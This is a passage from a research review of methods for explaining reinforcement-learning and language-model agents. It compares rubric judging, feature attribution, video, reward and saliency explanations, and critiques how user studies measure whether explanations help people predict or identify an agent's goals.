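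All of these numbers also depend on GPT-5's judgement, and the paper reports no comparison with human labels. The judge in Vineis and colleagues' study was lenient, which is a reason for caution here, although that judge was a different model and rated explanations rather than behaviour.

### Was the comparison with attribution fair?

Chaduvula and colleagues conclude that rubrics can reliably diagnose what went wrong in an agent's run, but feature attribution cannot. To compare the two, they reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each fault in the table, and trained a simple model to predict success from them. They then measured how much each fault mattered to the prediction using Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the inputs. Acting against the user's goal mattered most, followed by errors in tracking and incorrect use of tools.

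This test was unfair to attribution. The Shapley values explain the small prediction model and have no direct connection to the agent's decisions. They also could not have identified the step at which a run went wrong, because the researchers had removed the steps before calculating the values, whereas the rubric judge had read the whole log.

A fairer comparison would apply attribution to the agent itself. One could remove or alter each earlier message and tool result, one at a time, and measure how much the probability of the next action changes. If removing an outdated search result made the agent far less likely to cancel the wrong flight, attribution would have found the source of the error. The researchers could also plant known errors in some runs and count how often each method finds the right step, since nobody has checked whether the rubric judge finds it either.

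Chaduvula and colleagues argue more broadly that an explanation of an agent has to cover the whole trajectory. They may well be right, but this argument follows from how attribution works, and the experiment adds little support for it. They accept that attribution could be informative for single steps if it takes into account which other actions were available.

### One run or many

These methods differ in whether they explain a single run or describe behaviour across many.

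| Method | Records it uses | What a user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| SySLLM | 50 episodes in most tests | What the agent usually does, without reliable counts |
| Failure explanations (Suntharamoorthy and colleagues) | The end of one failed episode | Why that episode probably ended badly |
| TriEx | One decision at a time | Whether the stated reason fits the facts, and how often this is so over many decisions |
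| Structured reports (Vineis and colleagues) | One complete run | What the agent took for granted in that run |
| Rubrics (Chaduvula and colleagues) | Many runs, judged one at a time | Which faults occurred in each run, and how common they are overall |

An accurate count over many runs may still be too general to help someone predict the next run. Suppose an operator has structured reports on 200 bookings, and in 30 of them the agent booked a flight without any evidence about a bag the customer had asked for, a fault rate of 15%. If only 40 of the 200 customers had asked for a bag, the rate among them is 75%, and a customer who asks for one should expect to need to check the booking. Vineis and colleagues do not attempt a count like this, but their labels would allow it because each one belongs to a particular requirement.

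## Comparing methods by what users can do with them

An explanation that helps users predict an agent's next action may not help them decide when to take control, so a method's score depends heavily on the task researchers give participants.

User studies often ask only for opinions. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) want studies to also measure *actionability*, an explanation's ability to affect what people do. They compare tests for two purposes, debugging an agent and working alongside one.

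### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How often the explanation's model picks the policy's action | Whether anybody can understand or use the model |
| Predicting the next action | Whether users can anticipate one step | What the step is for, and where a series of steps leads |
| Predicting failure | Whether users expect trouble | What the policy will do when it fails |
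| Identifying the goal | Whether users know what the policy is trying to achieve | How it will go about it, including its mistakes |
| Choosing the better policy | Whether users can rank two policies | What either policy will do, since one telling clip may settle the choice |
| Knowing when to take over | Whether users step in at the right moments | Whether they did so from understanding or from general caution |
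| Satisfaction | Whether users like the explanation | Whether they learned anything true from it |

Researchers have mostly tested whether users can predict the next action, which is easy to check. Gyevnar and Towers warn that users may find this action easy to guess, and that one action explains little about a task that takes hundreds of steps. Knowing only the overall goal doesn't tell users what the agent will do along the way. Users might benefit most from knowing a sub-goal, such as "cross the nearest bridge", but there is no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers would probably have to label states by hand.

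Each test is also unsuitable for explanations that contain its answer. Predicting the next action is trivial when the explanation mentions it, as is identifying the goal when the explanation names it. Gyevnar and Towers also describe a test in which people say what change to the state would alter the action, but a counterfactual explanation already contains such a change. No single test can therefore rank every method in this report.

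How well users predict a policy can also depend as much on their skill at the task as on their knowledge of the policy. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) had people practise chess puzzles with a program's advice and then find the moves the program would rate best. Each puzzle had only one correct solution, so a strong player could predict the program perfectly without knowing anything about it. To test knowledge of a particular policy, a study needs cases where the policy does something a sensible person would not.

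Decisions about taking over have a similar complication. At the end of the study by Solomon and colleagues, participants chose whether they or the agent they had corrected would play the next round, and their bonus depended on the score. This decision is realistic, but the right choice depends on how well the person plays, so a poor player may be right to hand over to an agent they completely misunderstand.

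Satisfaction is the easiest measure to raise without helping users. Shymanski and colleagues gave some participants *placebic* explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Others read useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". They argue that almost any explanation satisfies people more than none, whatever its quality. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), whose experiments included advice on US Social Security, found that people were satisfied with placebic explanations too. Useful explanations measurably improved test performance, but satisfaction correlated only weakly with it.

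### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four kinds of explanation on the same question. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with its own reward:

- 1 point for each dot eaten
- 1 point for each power pill, and for each ghost eaten while a pill makes the ghosts edible
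- half a point for every step survived
- minus half a point for every step survived, so that the agent tries to lose a life quickly

One hundred people saw positions from the game, each with an explanation of one agent's decision, and picked that agent's goal from the four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions about each kind of explanation, which gave 1,600 answers.

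One explanation was a saliency map made with SARFA. Another was a sentence naming the agent's next action. A third used Temporal Reward Decomposition to show the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, in a chart with a written summary.

The last was a *dataset similarity explanation*, a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in the past. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, describes how it works. An encoder $E$ turns every recorded observation $o_i$ into a list of numbers. Given a new observation $\hat o$, the program finds the closest recorded one,

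$$i^* = \arg\min_i \lVert E(o_i) - E(\hat o)\rVert$$

and plays what followed it. To show a second possible future, it excludes the moments around the first match and searches again. Nobody has to write captions or name any features. The weakness is that there is always a closest match, however poor. If the track car has never met an icy bend, the program will probably play a clip of a dry one.

The video was the only explanation that clearly beat guessing for all four goals. The figure for each goal is the number of correct answers out of about 100.

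| Agent's goal | Video of a similar moment | Predicted rewards | Next action | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 41 | 31 | 25 | 27 |
| Eat power pills and ghosts | 69 | 31 | 18 | 21 |
| Survive | 58 | 27 | 46 | 27 |
| Lose a life | 45 | 51 | 26 | 16 |
| All goals | 53.0% | 34.9% | 28.7% | 22.5% |

Even with the video, people mistook the dot-eating agent for the one that goes after pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly (46 answers against 41). The two agents can look alike for several seconds because an agent on its way to a pill also eats dots.

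Participants seem to have learned only whether rewards were positive or negative from the predicted rewards. The agent trying to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, and participants identified it about half the time. For the other three agents, they ruled out "lose a life" in 275 answers and were right in 89 of those, or 32%. Guessing among the three remaining goals would have been right 33% of the time. The charts also showed how often rewards came, every two or three steps for dots and every 20 or 30 for pills and ghosts, but participants apparently could not connect those patterns with the goals.

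With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, people most often said it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the features people think matter for a goal differ from those the networks use. A simpler problem is that a bright ghost on the map could mean the agent is fleeing from it or running towards it.

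### Confidence and accuracy

Participants were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only about 38% of those were correct. With the video, confidence was some guide to accuracy, as high-confidence answers were right 60% of the time and unconfident ones 31%. (Only five answers were marked "very unconfident", too few to judge.) With the next action, the 48 very confident answers were right only 21% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Across participants, average confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.16).

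People also rated how easy each explanation made it to identify the goal and how well it helped them understand the goal. Neither rating correlated with accuracy. On a five-point scale for understanding, they gave descriptions of the next action 3.50 and the video 3.56, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. Predicted rewards came second for accuracy but last for understanding, at 3.01, so ratings alone would have favored describing the next action over showing predicted rewards.

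An earlier survey in Towers's thesis also asked only for ratings and preferences. It found that people preferred the new video explanations to older methods 83.3% of the time. The thesis now criticizes studies that rely on self-reports, including this survey.

### What one game and four methods cannot show

The ranking could easily change with the question. If people had to predict the next action, the sentence naming it would score 100%. SARFA came last here but did well in an experiment that Towers reviews, in which 40 chess players solved puzzles. They got 72% right with SARFA's maps and 57% without any map. With an older kind of saliency map they got 25%, so a bad explanation can be much worse than none. A map of the important pieces is a useful hint for finding a good move, so the players' higher score with SARFA doesn't show that they understood the program.

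The two methods that did best were the team's own, and both show something about the agent's future, which is what someone needs to answer a question about its goals. SARFA is only one way of making saliency maps, and participants with some training might have learned more from the reward charts. Each goal had one trained agent, and Towers and colleagues observed that the agents sometimes played badly. They also say that some participants found the instructions confusing, that four questions per method is few, and that the survey had no attention checks after the introduction.

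Someone who correctly names an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour. Two cars can both aim to finish a lap quickly and safely even if only one brakes for a patch of oil. The study did not ask participants what any agent would do next.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested both descriptions and predictions, with quite different results. They recruited 124 students with no AI training and built a small strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four objects each turn. The tank gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage.

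For each of 14 decisions, the students predicted the agent's target, gave their reasons, and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing else. A second also saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the expected reward of each type, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described in their own words how the agent made decisions. The researchers marked these descriptions for four main ideas, such as that the agent maximises its score and prefers to attack enemies.

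People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The two explanations also drew attention to different things. The agent overestimated how much reward it would lose by harming its friends, because it had sometimes attacked them at random during training and learned to predict that loss. Only eight people noticed this, and all of them had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen saliency maps.

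However, these scores may overstate the benefit of the reward bars. The tutorial described the bars as the agent's prediction of its future score, and participants earned a quarter of the marks for saying that the agent "maximises its score". Of the 46 people who said this, 36 had seen the bars. The statement is correct, but it applies to almost any RL agent and is little help in predicting which object this one will attack.

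No explanation was consistently best for predictions, and no group improved as the session went on. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. One person with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. With four possible targets and six types of reward, they had 24 bars to consider, each with five saliency maps. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same study, reports that people with both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

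The reward bars helped most when the agent did something odd. The agent ignored enemy tanks whenever another enemy was present, even if a tank was threatening a friendly city. In the three situations with an enemy tank, both groups that saw the bars predicted the agent's behavior better than both groups that did not, but 77% of all participants still got one of these situations wrong. At two other decisions, no group did better than guessing.

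With about 30 people per group and 14 decisions to compare, some of these differences will be due to chance. The group with both explanations also saw more detailed saliency maps than the group with maps alone, so the study can't fully separate the effect of combining explanations from that of adding detail. But it does show why a single average can mislead, since an explanation that helps users with surprising decisions but hinders them on obvious ones could appear to have no effect.

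### Explanations during teamwork

People in these studies had time to think, but *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations given while people worked with an agent. It used *Overcooked-AI*, a standard test of teamwork in which two players share a kitchen, fetch ingredients and try not to block each other.

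The agent has two levels: a manager that chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and a worker that carries it out. The explanation announces the chosen subtask, such as "I want to put onion in pot", so it reflects a decision that controls the agent. But the manager can choose a different subtask at every time step, and constant announcements overwhelmed people in pilot tests. The final system made announcements only at certain moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and waited at least six seconds between them.

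The 38 participants, nearly all experienced gamers, played four rounds of 80 seconds. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 read explanations on the screen and 10 heard them. The group without explanations averaged 125 points and the two groups with explanations averaged 114, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). The text and audio groups did equally well, and ratings of workload and teamwork did not differ significantly either.

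Scores rose by 11.2 points per round with audio explanations, 8.0 with text and 5.4 with none, but these differences were not significant. Fernandes and Sardinha think explanations may help people adapt to the agent faster. But if the groups ended with similar scores, the one that improved fastest must have started lowest, so the explanations could instead have distracted people at first.

The study was too small to be conclusive. An experiment needs roughly 64 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, which is about the size of the effect in this study. Several people in the text group also said they did not notice the messages until later rounds. And the agent sometimes switched subtasks halfway, so it did not do what it had just announced.

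Gyevnar and Towers point out that a team can score well without explanations. To judge whether explanations are useful, they suggest measuring both the team's score and the number of conflicts, such as when two players block each other or start the same job. Counting conflicts would test more directly whether the person knew what the agent was about to do, though conflicts are hard to measure.

### What a fair comparison needs

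A study needs a group that sees no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend one for every study, but suggest that a plain description of the next action could sometimes replace it. In the goal study, the description of the next action came closest to this baseline, but no group saw the position alone. That comparison can matter because an explanation may not improve predictions. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer and colleagues found that people predicted a Pac-Man agent's behaviour equally well from saliency maps of objects and from ordinary screenshots. The maps did change some answers. In one case, 75% of those with screenshots expected Pac-Man to go left, mostly because of a cherry there, while 60% of those with maps expected it to continue down.

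A study that measures satisfaction also needs a group that receives placebic explanations, because the attention alone may please people. Shymanski and colleagues propose these explanations as the standard baseline.

Studies of explanations that include video need a control group that watches ordinary video of the same length. In the goal study, people with the similarity explanation saw the agent in action, while people with the other explanations saw a single position. Almost any clip may show that an agent's goal is to lose a life, so a random clip might have worked just as well. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 53% came from finding a similar moment. The HIGHLIGHTS experiments had such a control, but the prototype study with *Car Racing* did not.

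The test cases should also differ from the examples in ways that help show what a person has understood. *ConSim* (2025) describes a common procedure in which participants get a general explanation, study some examples with the model's answers, and then predict its answers to new examples. But the new examples can be almost identical to the old ones. If someone has watched the track car brake at 80 km/h, a test at 82 km/h shows little, whereas a test at 40 km/h can help show which of the three braking rules that person has in mind. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) calls this kind of test *counterfactual simulation*. People see one case with its explanation, then predict what happens when something in it changes.

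Scores also need correcting for what people could have got right anyway. If $p$ is the share of correct answers with the explanation and $b$ the share without it, a simple correction is

$$\frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

which is 0 for no improvement and 1 for a perfect score. With $b = 0.25$, the scores in the goal study become 0.37 for the video, 0.13 for predicted rewards, 0.05 for the next action and −0.03 for saliency maps.

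Measuring $b$ is better than assuming that people guess evenly. In Anderson and colleagues' study, even guessing among four targets would give 25%, but people without explanations got at least 75% right at four of the 14 decisions. Participants in the goal study also favoured some answers. When shown only the next action, they correctly identified the surviving agent 46 times out of 100, but they also chose "survive" in 98 of the 300 answers about other agents, or 33%. The explanation therefore accounts for about 13 percentage points of their accuracy, not the 21 that a 25% baseline would suggest.

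A corrected score is still hard to compare between policies, because some policies are more predictable than others. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains language models to behave as their explanations describe, uses a score that counts only what an observer could not have predicted without the explanation. Training the model's behaviour raised the accuracy of an observer who had not seen the explanation from 73.0% to 78.5%. This left less for the explanation to add, which hurt its score even though the model had become easier to predict. Methods should therefore be compared on the same policies and test cases. This rarely happens. Towers reviewed 43 papers on explainable RL and found that only 14 had tested their explanations on people and very few had published their code.

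Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models in place of participants. *ConSim* does this, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can answer without using the explanation. A model trained on a lot of text about Ms. Pac-Man might work out an agent's goal from the position alone and score just as well with a useless explanation as with a good one. Testing the model without any explanation would reveal this. Even a model that did use the explanation might easily handle the 24 reward bars and their saliency maps that Anderson and colleagues' participants struggled with.
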